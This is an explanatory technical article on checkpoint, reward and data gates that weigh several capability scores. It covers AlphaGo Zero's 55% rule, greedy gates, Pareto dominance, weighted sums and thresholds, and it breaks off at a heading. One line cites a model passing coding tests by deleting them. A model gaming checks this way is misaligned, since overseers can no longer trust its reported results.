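# Training gates that use several capability scores instead of one

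## What a training gate decides

A training gate is a rule that allows a reward to count, or a new version of a machine-learning model to replace the old one, only if measured scores meet stated conditions. Most gates use a single score, such as the share of test problems a model solves or games it wins. A gate that uses several scores, such as one for reasoning and another for truthfulness, needs a way to decide what happens when one score rises and another falls.

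A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training changes in many small steps. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. The incumbent is the version now in use, and the candidate is its proposed replacement. A metric is any procedure that turns a model's behaviour into a number.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a complete response or sequence of actions, called a rollout, and a program or another model gives it a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. A reward therefore changes the model directly, whereas a metric on a finished checkpoint has no effect until a person or a rule acts on it. The same measurement is often used as both.

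### Data, rewards and checkpoints

When a model is learning to write code, a data gate removes a broken exercise before the model trains on it. A reward gate withholds credit from a particular solution, for instance because it passed the tests by deleting them. A checkpoint gate measures the model after a stretch of training and either keeps the whole new version or goes back to the old one. Going back discards whatever the new version learned well along with whatever it learned badly, but of the three, only a checkpoint gate can undo an update after the damage shows.

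A training gate is unrelated to the "gating network" found inside some models, which is a learned component that routes each input to one part of the model or another. A gating network has its own weights, runs every time someone uses the model, and does not determine which training results are kept.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much a data gate can matter. One language model with four billion weights played two roles. As proposer it wrote short Python programs, each with an input, and as solver it predicted what those programs would print. The gate admitted a program to the training pool only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. The researchers varied the rewards. A "grounded" solver reward compared the answer with the program's true output. An "intrinsic" solver reward depended on whether the answer agreed with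 the solver's other attempts at the same problem, right or wrong.

Before training, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. With the gate on, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% under all three reward combinations tested. With the gate off, it fell below 1% under all four combinations tested, including the one in which both roles had grounded rewards. In that run, the pool had filled with programs whose output depended on accidents such as the order in which Python prints a set. Rewarding correct answers is of little use for such programs because they have no stable correct output.

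The case for a data gate depends on whether the environment can produce broken tasks. Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without it, but the second claim is too strong as a general statement. When they repeated the test in a toy language in which every program has exactly one output, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53% without a gate. Only the solvers rewarded for self-agreement got clearly worse.

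In a follow-up in the same study, the researchers let a fixed fraction of the failing programs through the gate. Accuracy on the task the model was training for was still 65% at 20% leakage, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. At 40% leakage, a combined score that averaged in easier and less related problems was 33%, slightly above its value before training, so anyone watching only that score would have thought the run was fine.

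### The 55% rule in Go

The best-known checkpoint gate comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. DeepMind (2017), the laboratory that built it, described the training as a loop in which the program plays against itself, its neural network learns from those games to predict moves and winners, and the updated network goes back into the program for another round. A bad update makes the program play worse, and those worse games become the next round's training data.

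DeepMind used a match to decide which network would generate the self-play games. Training produced a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and each checkpoint played 400 games against the best network so far. If the checkpoint won more than 55% of them, it became the new best network and generated the next self-play games, 25,000 per round. Otherwise the old network kept generating them.

The extra five points were meant to keep a candidate from passing by luck. Between two equally strong players, the share of wins in 400 games has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a candidate no better than the incumbent clears 55% about one time in fifty. The margin also rejects most small improvements. A candidate that would win 52% of games in the long run clears the bar only about one time in ten.

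DeepMind dropped the rule within two months. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented the successor, AlphaZero, which has no evaluation match and no best player. It keeps one network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest weights. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, still draws this contrast between AlphaZero and its predecessor.

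AlphaZero, which trained without a gate, won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained with one for three days, so a gate is not necessary for superhuman play. The match doesn't show whether the gate helped AlphaGo Zero, because the two programs also differed in how they handled the symmetries of the board and in how Silver and colleagues set the search parameters.

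Open Go projects kept using gates. Leela Zero, a volunteer-run reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, played each new network against its current best and used the result to decide whether to promote it. KataGo, which Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, has a much looser test: a candidate needs 100 wins in 200 games. An equally strong candidate passes slightly more than half the time, and one that would win only 48% of games in the long run still passes about three times in ten. The test reliably stops only networks that have gone badly wrong. The gating matches needed only two graphics processors, in a training run that used up to 28. To make the result less noisy, Wu switched off most of the random exploration that self-play games use for learning.

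All these gates used wins, and so, mostly, did the training. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) used different measures for the two. They trained a variant of Leela Zero on a small board to maximise its margin of victory in points, but promoted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games, by any margin. They wanted a network that wins by maximising its score. The resulting player was coherent but fairly weak, and lost 14 of 15 games to a strong human amateur. Several times it lost from a balanced position after trying to extend its lead when a narrow win was available. Although the gate measured the right thing, it could only select from the networks that training produced.

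The same project shows that a gate's own match records can overstate progress. Pasqualini and colleagues first calculated Elo ratings for their networks using only the gating matches. On the Elo scale, a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. By these ratings, the networks gained about 3,600 points between the fourth promotion and the fifty-sixth, but a rough calibration against outside opponents put the gain at 1,950. Some inflation is expected, because a network had to do well in a gating match to be promoted, and that same match supplied its rating.

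### The greedy gate

The simplest checkpoint gate has no margin at all. If *s* is the score on some validation set, meaning a collection of test problems held back from training, the greedy gate accepts the candidate whenever

*s*(candidate) > *s*(incumbent).

A gate that accepts any higher score may accept a lucky result, because the score comes from a finite set of problems. A developer who consults the same set round after round also gradually selects for quirks of that set. The rule is still common because it is easy to write and seems hard to object to.

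Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, counted the resulting mistakes. Each of their candidates kept the language model fixed and changed the software around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and workflow. These candidates were not strictly checkpoints, but the gate's decision has the same form. Over 30 rounds, with five repeats on each of six combinations of benchmark and model, an average of 45.59% of the updates that the greedy gate accepted were not improvements. In the worst combination, close to two thirds were not.

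Averaged over the six combinations, agents under the greedy gate still finished about 23.6 points above where they began. Agents under the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, which accepts a new version only with statistical evidence, finished 24.8 points up. The gates differed far more in the largest fall from an earlier high, which averaged about 5 points under the greedy gate and 0.05 under theirs. A developer who cares only about the final score might reasonably ignore these drops, but they should matter to one who releases each accepted version to users.

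### What a gate buys

The clearest evidence on the value of a checkpoint gate comes from simulated robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, started with a model with seven billion weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. At first, it succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts in each of two suites of ten household-style tasks, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial. In every round, the model practised, the simulator marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the training software updated the weights from those attempts in three successive blocks.

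At the gate, the researchers drew 20 new object placements for each task and ran the candidate and its parent on the same 200 episodes. They kept the candidate if its success rate was at least as high as the parent's. This strict gate is nearly the same as the greedy gate, but it accepts ties and draws new placements each round, which avoids overfitting to a fixed validation set through repeated use.

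For the main test of the gate, the researchers deliberately chose a poor training method. The model imitated its own successful attempts, and this particular recipe made it worse over time. Some runs used the strict gate and others accepted every update, with the same amount of training compute. After six rounds on LIBERO-Spatial, the average success rate on the benchmark's standard test, over three runs of each kind, had changed as follows.

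| Rule | Start | After six rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | 60.20% | 58.00% | −2.20 points |
| Accept everything | 59.33% | 45.53% | −13.80 points |

The gated runs' advantage held on both suites and in every paired run. It was smaller on 1,000 newly sampled LIBERO-Spatial placements, where the gated runs ended 8.4 points ahead, short of the 10-point threshold the researchers had set in advance. One additional ungated run on LIBERO-Spatial did much worse than the others, falling to 1.2%.

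The gated runs still lost 2.20 points, even though a candidate could replace its parent only if it scored at least as well. Noise in the gate's measurements is a likely reason. Wang and colleagues report that the measured difference between a candidate and its parent has a standard deviation of 3.4 points even when the training method stays the same, so a slightly worse candidate will often look equal or better. A gate can also only reject the candidates that a bad training method produces; it cannot improve the method.

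The researchers also tried a more relaxed gate, which let a candidate fall up to 5 points below its parent if it also stayed within 5 points of the model that started the run. Without the second condition, 5-point drops could add up to 60 points over twelve rounds. After twelve rounds, the relaxed and strict gates finished within 2 points of each other on every test. The relaxed gate was slightly ahead, but not by the 2 points needed to count as an improvement. This is encouraging for gates that tolerate small losses, but the researchers made the comparison with a training method that worked, where few updates do serious harm. It is therefore little evidence of how the relaxed gate would perform with the failing method.

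In one of the study's runs, a continuation under the relaxed guard, the share of successful practice attempts fell from 58% to 32%, then to 10%, and eventually to 3%, while the retained model's validation score stayed at about 65%. The two numbers measured different things because the robot's movements were chosen with deliberate randomness in practice but not in validation. The gate used only the validation score and so did not take the decline in practice into account, which should worry anyone who relies on a single score. Wang and colleagues left this continuation out of their comparison with conventional training and disclosed that they had decided to do so after seeing the records.

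### Four checkpoints

Suppose a laboratory has a current language model and three candidates to replace it. It scores all four models out of 100 on reasoning, tool use (operating software such as a search engine or a calculator), truthfulness, and refusal of harmful requests. Higher is better on every measure, and we treat the scores as exact for now.

| Checkpoint | Reasoning | Tool use | Truthfulness | Refusal of harmful requests |
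|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| A | 72 | 61 | 62 | 89 |
| B | 64 | 66 | 71 | 90 |
| C | 61 | 70 | 74 | 84 |

A greedy gate on reasoning would accept any of the three candidates, and a laboratory that keeps the highest scorer would keep A. Reasoning would then have risen by 12 points and truthfulness fallen by 8. The rule does not account for that loss because truthfulness is not one of its inputs. Once A is the incumbent, anyone checking the next candidate's truthfulness would compare it with A's 62, and the earlier 70 would be lost unless someone had recorded it.

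The choice of metric changes which candidate, if any, the laboratory keeps. If it judged candidates only on tool use or only on truthfulness, it would keep C, and refusal of harmful requests would fall from 90 to 84. If it judged them only on refusal, no candidate would beat the incumbent, so a greedy gate would reject all three. The robot experiment's rule, which accepts ties, would keep B.

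## Choosing the capabilities that make up the vector

A model's capability vector is its list of separate scores, one for each capability or behaviour measured, and each score is called a component. Each number in the table of four checkpoints depends on decisions that the table does not show. Before a laboratory can give the incumbent 70 for truthfulness, someone has to choose the questions, decide what counts as a truthful answer and combine the marks.

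*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding which changes to itself a software agent may keep. The procedure requires every component of the capability vector to have a scoring rule, a task population, a method of aggregation and a direction of preference. Lonkar tested it only in a statistical simulation, but the reason for these requirements doesn't depend on the simulation. Without them, two people could measure the same checkpoint and report different values for the same component.

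### Defining a component

The scoring rule turns a response into a number, and seemingly minor choices affect that number. *No Second Run* (2026) describes tests of checkpoints of one language model on the same benchmarks under several protocols, or ways of running the test. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the scores under each protocol changed relative to one another from checkpoint to checkpoint. A laboratory that used only one protocol could therefore mistake a change in how the model responds to that protocol for a change in its programming ability.

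Scores can also depend on whether the model is tested before or after fine-tuning. Between two checkpoints in that study, the average score fell from 61.41 to 60.76 when researchers tested the model directly, but rose from 66.22 to 66.83 when they first trained it a little to follow instructions. The amount of extra training varied with the stage of the run, which may explain part of the difference. Still, "coding now" and "coding after fine-tuning" are separate components, and a laboratory has to decide which one it wants.

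A score's task population is the set of tasks it should represent. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for what models lose in later training, measured willingness to answer separately on harmless questions, unsafe requests and requests with missing information. A model should answer ordinary arithmetic questions but refuse to help with a crime, so neither a higher nor a lower refusal rate across both would be clearly better.

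A badly chosen rule can reward a useless model. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, includes a leaderboard where a trivial program could match the headline metric by labelling every case unsafe. The refusal column in the table of four checkpoints has the same weakness, because a model that refused everything would score 100. The laboratory should add a component that measures how often the model answers ordinary requests.

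Components can also be on different scales. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard that mixes percentages with an Elo rating and a score that penalises invented answers. Zhu rescaled each benchmark to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the models. This makes the scores comparable, but each model's score then depends on which other models are included.

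### Cost, delay and dangerous knowledge

Lower is better for some measurements. Lonkar's examples are cost and latency, the time a user waits for a response. The laboratory can convert latency into a score that rises as the wait shrinks. With a ceiling of 10 seconds, the formula 1 − *t*/10 gives 0.8 for a two-second response and 0.6 for a four-second one. Alternatively, the laboratory can leave latency in seconds and set a limit. A limit works better where users stop noticing further savings, because the converted score keeps rising after that point.

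Knowledge useful for making weapons is a harder case, because a higher score means a more dangerous model. Rewarding low scores would favour models that know less chemistry in general, because dangerous chemistry overlaps with ordinary chemistry. A ceiling avoids this by requiring the candidate to stay below a stated level without rewarding it for going lower. Lonkar treats requirements of this kind, such as resource limits and restrictions on tools, as mandatory checks that no task score can offset.

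A low score on such a test may also mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to share it. Refusal offers some protection against an ordinary user, but much less against someone who can retrain the weights. The laboratory therefore needs one component for the model's knowledge, measured with refusals suppressed, and another for the answers it gives users. The table of four checkpoints covers only refusal.

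### Primary and protected roles

A primary objective is a score that a candidate must improve. A protected capability is a score that must not fall by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Each role applies to one round of development, so tool use might be primary in one round and protected in the next.

Lonkar requires a candidate to beat the incumbent on a primary objective but to stay close to a fixed reference version on a protected capability. A candidate that came after A would therefore still have to come close to the original truthfulness score of 70, not A's 62.

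The laboratory has to settle the roles, scoring rules and margins before anyone sees the results, because almost any candidate looks good under roles chosen to suit it. With a margin of two points, someone who likes A can make reasoning the primary objective and protect tool use and refusal, and A passes. Someone who likes C can make tool use primary and protect reasoning and truthfulness, and C passes. Both arrangements sound sensible, but each leaves out the score on which the preferred candidate did badly. If the laboratory had made reasoning primary in advance and protected the other three scores, only B would have passed.

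### Measuring overlap

Two components that always rise and fall together give the laboratory little more information than one. Correlation, *r*, is the usual measure of how closely two scores move together. It is 1 when they rise together in a perfect linear relationship, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls linearly as the other rises. Many of the studies below apply it to models' ranks instead of their raw scores.

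Researchers often use principal component analysis to examine a whole vector of scores. It replaces the scores with uncorrelated weighted sums, ordered by how much of the variation among the models each one captures. If the first sum captures nearly all of the variation, the models differ mainly along one dimension, which researchers call a general factor.

The effective dimension summarises how evenly the variation spreads over these sums. For *k* standardised scores, let λ₁ to λₖ be the variances of the weighted sums. Then

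*d* = *k*² / (λ₁² + … + λₖ²) = *k*² / (*k* + 2 × the sum of *r*² over all pairs of scores).

The result lies between 1 and *k*. For a vector of four scores, it works out as follows.

| Correlations among four scores | Share of variance in the largest sum | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4.00 |
| 0.9 within each of two pairs, none between the pairs | 47.5% | 2.21 |
| 0.8 between every pair | 85% | 1.37 |

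The formula for effective dimension squares each correlation and so discards its sign. Across the four checkpoints, reasoning and truthfulness have a correlation of −0.90, which gives the pair an effective dimension of 1.10, the same as a correlation of +0.90 would give. A laboratory that dropped truthfulness as a duplicate would stop measuring a capability that fell when reasoning improved. A low effective dimension is a reason to check the individual correlations, since only strongly positive ones suggest duplication.

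### One general factor, or several

Benchmark scores are strongly correlated across models. Zhu's July 2026 data covered 96 configurations of recent models with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75% for one factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both used data from the same leaderboard operator, Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent confirmations.

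The share depends on the benchmarks and models in the sample. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% with five benchmarks and 19 models. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, put it at about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of tests and filled in missing scores with estimates. Krakauer also found that the share fell from 92% to 64% after models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived, but the last period contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

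A general factor across models need not be a single underlying ability, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard was largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop just missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, so Zhu reported a failed test, although two other analyses would have passed it. Gate designers should likewise set roles and margins in advance and keep to them even when another analysis would give a pass.

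Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one ability drives performance on everything, from a "contingent" one, in which abilities are separate and developers invest in improving each one. A gate could measure only reasoning in a deep world, because tool use should improve with it, but a developer who works only on reasoning in a contingent world has no reason to expect that. Epoch AI found a weak second component that separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. The Claude models were relatively good at operating software and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent view, which seems right given that the component was only borderline significant.

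The estimate of roughly three to five effective dimensions comes from *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026). Wang applied the formula above to three leaderboards, first to all the models and then to the half with the highest average scores.

| Leaderboard | Number of scores | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Extended version | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
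| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |

The estimate holds only for strong models, and it depends on the tests. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks gave an estimate of 7.12. The three results support one another less than they appear to, because the extended version includes all six tests from the first row and LiveBench's top half has only 19 models. None of the suites in the table covers safety. The estimate does not imply that a laboratory should measure four things.

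### How a new checkpoint can reverse a ranking

Wang also shows that if the effective dimension is below *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of models, adding one model can reverse the order of two others under any method that rescales scores to fit the comparison pool.

The four checkpoints show how this happens. Suppose the laboratory rescales each column so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then averages the columns. B has the highest average, 0.67, and C is second with 0.52. A failed training run then produces checkpoint D, which scores 62 for reasoning, 62 for tool use, 65 for truthfulness and 60 for refusal. D comes last, but adding it widens the range of refusal scores from 6 points to 30, so C's refusal score of 84 is rescaled to 0.8 instead of 0. C's average rises to 0.72 and it overtakes B, though neither model has changed.

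Effective dimension cannot exceed *n* − 1, so Wang's condition holds for almost every real pool. With the rescaling used here, adding a model can change the rankings even when the two numbers are equal, contrary to Wang's claim. Suppose three models score (50, 60), (70, 60) and (60, 50) on two tests. The test scores are uncorrelated, so the effective dimension is 2, which equals *n* − 1. Adding a fourth model that scores (60, 100) still reverses the order of the first and third.

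The remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, so that a checkpoint's score depends only on its own results.

### Correlations within a training run

A gate usually compares checkpoints from the same run, often a few hours of training apart. Correlations from leaderboards, which include both small old models and large new ones, may not carry over to these comparisons. A correlation can weaken or disappear when the sample covers only a narrow band of overall strength, a problem statisticians call restriction of range.

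Suppose each of two scores is the sum of a model's overall strength and a part specific to that score. Let *G* be the variance of strength across the models, *S* the variance of each specific part, and *c* the covariance between the specific parts, which is negative if gains on one tend to accompany losses on the other. If strength is independent of the specific parts, then

*r* = (*G* + *c*) / (*G* + *S*).

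If *S* is 25 and *c* is −15, the correlation is 0.91 among models of very different strength (*G* = 400) and −0.38 among checkpoints of one run (*G* = 4). The trade-off exists in both groups, but large differences in strength hide it in the first. With no trade-off (*c* = 0), the correlation would fall from 0.94 to 0.14 but stay positive. Narrowing the range of strength can therefore erase a positive correlation by itself, but the correlation turns negative only if there is a real trade-off between the scores.

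Wang's table fits this account, since effective dimension rises on every leaderboard when the weaker half of the models is removed. Some of the rise may come from measurement noise, which makes up more of the variation when models have similar scores.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found that the correlation between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, changed sign depending on which models from the Open LLM Leaderboard were included. It was about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 among 188 models with more detailed public results. Controlling for model size barely changed the negative correlation. Sha and Zhao suspect that how the 188 models ended up in the sample, or differences in training style, played a part. Both correlations were measured across separate models, not checkpoints of one run.

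Small samples can make two scores appear to trade off by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. A laboratory with six or seven checkpoints should expect false trade-offs as well as real ones.

Direct measurements of correlations within a run are scarce. The closest evidence comes from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each of five sizes of Qwen3, they trained 10 to 18 versions from the same starting point, changing only the learning rate and a setting that controls how far the model may drift from it. Overall strength therefore varied far less than it does across a leaderboard.

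Across versions, scores on seven fixed-answer tests of mathematics, science, common sense, truthfulness and instruction-following were weakly correlated on average, with mean correlations from −0.10 to 0.27 depending on model size. Correlations between individual pairs of tests ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Scores on four chat tests, in which another model judged the responses, were much more closely correlated, with means from 0.47 to 0.84. With so few versions, correlations between unrelated tests would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.24 to 0.33. The standard deviation for the fixed-answer tests was larger at every model size, from 0.37 to 0.64, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the variation.

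These were finished versions from separate short runs, so the result is only suggestive for checkpoints of a single run. Mahadik and colleagues have released scores for intermediate checkpoints, which others could use to calculate the missing figures. An older study, *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024), also reports trade-offs between tasks among 16 checkpoints from different fine-tuning and preference-training runs, which appeared without being selected for.

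The leaderboard pattern may hold reasonably well over a whole first training run, because the model starts with no capabilities and most scores will rise together. It is a poor guide to late checkpoints and short fine-tuning runs, where most gates operate.

### Few components or many

Each capability in the vector costs money to test. Evaluation took about 29% of the computing in Mahadik and colleagues' project, which used about 11,800 hours on high-end GPUs. A laboratory that tests checkpoints frequently has a strong incentive to keep the vector small.

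However, small tests are noisy. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a quick test with 19 cases for choosing among checkpoints of a coding assistant. In the two runs that produced released models, scores ranged from 14 to 19. If a model would pass 90% of such cases in the long run, its score on a random 19 has a standard deviation of about 1.3 cases, so a gap of one case is weak evidence of a real difference. *MaP* (2025) also reports scores rising and dropping sharply late in training. Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints before testing made the scores steadier on most benchmarks. With a fixed testing budget, using fewer components allows more test cases for each.

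Duplicate tests also distort averages. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns that a capability measured repeatedly gets extra weight in a combined score. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between two tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro added almost no new information (removing it changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02), yet without it the model in first place dropped to fourth.

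The vector should have many components because training can damage abilities nobody was trying to change. Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal material. Its scores rose slightly on standard tests of knowledge (0.4%) and instruction following (0.7%), but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A gate based only on those two tests would have accepted the new version.

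Thede and colleagues' suite has 52 metrics, and they report that the correlations between metrics show little redundancy across the capabilities it covers. Noise in individual metrics can also lower correlations, so this finding does not establish that a gate needs all 52. Thede and colleagues express each result as a change from the starting model, which makes the suite more relevant to gate design than a leaderboard, because a gate's decision also depends on the change from one version to the next.

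The case for many components is strongest for protected capabilities, where the danger is a loss that no one notices. Primary objectives can be few, since the developer knows what the training was supposed to improve. To decide which protected scores to drop, a laboratory should look at how scores changed across its past candidates. If two scores have moved together through many updates, the laboratory can run the test that is easier to run every time and the other one occasionally. Wang's selection method needs only seven of twelve benchmarks to cover 90% of the variation among strong models, but it works from differences between models, so it cannot identify which abilities the next round of training will damage.

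## Rules for accepting a checkpoint on several scores

An acceptance rule for a capability vector must determine whether candidate A's 12-point gain in reasoning makes up for its 8-point loss in truthfulness. Existing rules lead to different decisions because they rest on different assumptions about what the scores are worth. The table shows each candidate's change from the incumbent, with the scores still treated as exact.

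| Candidate | Reasoning | Tool use | Truthfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | +1 | −8 | −1 |
| B | +4 | +6 | +1 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +10 | +4 | −6 |

### Dominance over the incumbent

One checkpoint dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A dominance gate accepts a candidate only if it dominates the incumbent. B passes because it improves on three scores and ties on one. A fails because it is worse on truthfulness and refusal, and C fails because it is worse on refusal.

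In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a system edits the software around an agent that operates computer programs through their screens. The system keeps an edit only if the agent's score rises on at least one of two sets of tasks and falls on neither. It finds its edits by studying the first set in detail but receives only total scores for the second, so the rule mainly guards against edits that help only on the first set.

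A dominance rule can be applied without deciding how much truthfulness a point of reasoning is worth. However, it rejects any checkpoint that loses ground on even one score, including one that gains 30 points on reasoning and loses a tenth of a point on refusal. It also gets stricter with each added score. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a candidate would dominate the incumbent one time in 16 with four scores and one time in 1,024 with ten.

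The rule may also leave several candidates. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of checkpoints that no other available checkpoint dominates. If two of them had passed the gate, the laboratory would have needed another way to choose between them.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1.

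The gate accepts the candidate with the highest *S* if that score is higher than the incumbent's. This is the usual form of scalarisation, which turns several scores into one number. The rule always ranks all the candidates, but which one comes first depends on the weights.

| Weights for reasoning, tool use, truthfulness, refusal | Incumbent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 70.00 | 71.00 | **72.75** | 72.25 |
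| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 64.0 | **71.6** | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 70.2 | **72.1** |

Weights determine how much a gain in one score can offset a loss in another. In the second row, a one-point gain in reasoning offsets a seven-point loss in truthfulness. With those weights, A would have beaten the incumbent even with a truthfulness score of zero, which is presumably not what anyone choosing a weight of 0.7 for reasoning intended.

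Modest changes in the weights can also change the winner. Suppose the laboratory starts with equal weights, then changes one and divides the rest equally among the other three scores. A overtakes B once reasoning's weight exceeds 38.5%, and C overtakes B once refusal's weight drops below 18.2%. It would be hard to justify giving refusal a weight of 25% rather than 18%.

The weights matter less when the scores are closely related. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes a gate on an agent's checkpoints that uses

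*S* = 100 × (0.8 × pass¹ + 0.2 × pass⁴).

Here pass¹ is the average success rate and pass⁴ is the chance that the agent succeeds on all four attempts at the same task. The gate tests three checkpoints from late in training and adopts the best one if its *S* exceeds that of the current weights. A one-point fall in average success is acceptable if pass⁴ rises by more than four points. Both numbers come from the same attempts at the same tasks, so they will seldom move far in opposite directions, whereas reasoning and truthfulness scores can, as A shows.

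### A balanced checkpoint that no weights select

Some checkpoints can never win a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose three checkpoints score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two tests. With weight *w* on the first test and 1 − *w* on the second, their sums are

10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4.

Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so one of the two specialists always has a weighted score of at least 5, which is higher than the balanced checkpoint's. But neither specialist dominates the balanced checkpoint, because each scores 0 on a test where the balanced checkpoint scores 4.

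On a graph, the straight line joining the specialists passes through (5, 5), so (4, 4) lies below it. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge of the set. A Pareto front with a dent like this is called non-convex.

If the laboratory weighs only reasoning and truthfulness, it selects B when reasoning's weight is between 0.50 and 0.53, C when the weight is lower, and A when it is higher. Had B scored 70.5 for truthfulness instead of 71, the laboratory could not have selected it with any weights on those two scores, even though B would still have beaten the incumbent on both. Adjusting the weights to find a compromise would then have moved the choice straight from C to A.

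The weighted sum is a reasonable choice here if only the average matters and the laboratory can afford to run two models. Sending half the requests to each specialist gives (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4), and sending each request to the specialist with the right skill does better still. This defence is less persuasive for a capability such as refusing harmful requests, where a specialist with a score of 0 would do damage on its half of the traffic.

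A rule that judges each candidate by its worst score does select the balanced checkpoint. The worst-case rule takes the candidate with the largest value of

minᵢ [*s*ᵢ(candidate) − *s*ᵢ(incumbent)],

meaning the change on whichever score did worst. Against an incumbent at (0, 0), the specialists' worst changes are 0 and the balanced checkpoint's is 4. In the main example the worst changes are −8 for A, 0 for B and −6 for C, so B comes first. Keeping the incumbent also has a worst change of 0, however, so B needs a tie-breaker, such as the average change. With that tie-breaker, the rule accepts a candidate in exactly the cases where a dominance gate would, and it can also choose among several that pass.

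The worst-case rule gives a point the same weight on every score and counts only the worst change. It would keep the incumbent over a candidate that gained 20 points on three scores and lost one point on the fourth.

### Minimum thresholds

A threshold rule accepts a checkpoint if every score *s*ᵢ is at least its own floor *t*ᵢ. With floors of 60 for reasoning, 60 for tool use, 68 for truthfulness and 88 for refusal, only candidate B passes. Lowering the refusal floor to 84 allows C to pass, and lowering the truthfulness floor to 62 allows A to pass.

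This rule suits scores for which a certain level is good enough and high scores elsewhere cannot make up for missing it. On its own, the rule does not require a checkpoint to improve on the incumbent. A checkpoint that scored exactly 60, 60, 68 and 88 would pass, although it is no better than the incumbent on any score and worse on two.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, requires a checkpoint to meet four conditions before it ships. Developers must fix the thresholds before the run starts. The checkpoint must score higher than the starting model on a held-out set of at least 500 problems, by more than the expected noise. Its rewards must still vary between rollouts, it must not have drifted too far from the starting model, and few of its tool calls may be malformed.

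The guide treats entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, differently because low entropy can be a warning sign but can also mean that the model has settled on good answers. Low entropy blocks a checkpoint only if the rewards have also stopped varying and the held-out score hasn't moved. So even a strict "pass everything" rule may need conditions that combine several measurements.

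Floors become more useful when the laboratory maximises one score among the checkpoints that clear them. Unlike a weighted sum, this method can select any checkpoint on the Pareto front. To select a checkpoint X on the front, the laboratory sets the floors on all scores but one to X's own values. Any checkpoint that cleared those floors and beat X on the remaining score would dominate X, so none can exist. For instance, among the checkpoints that meet a floor of 3 on the second test, (4, 4) scores highest on the first. The laboratory still has to find suitable floors, and if it sets them too high, no checkpoint will pass.

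### Priority orders and hard gates

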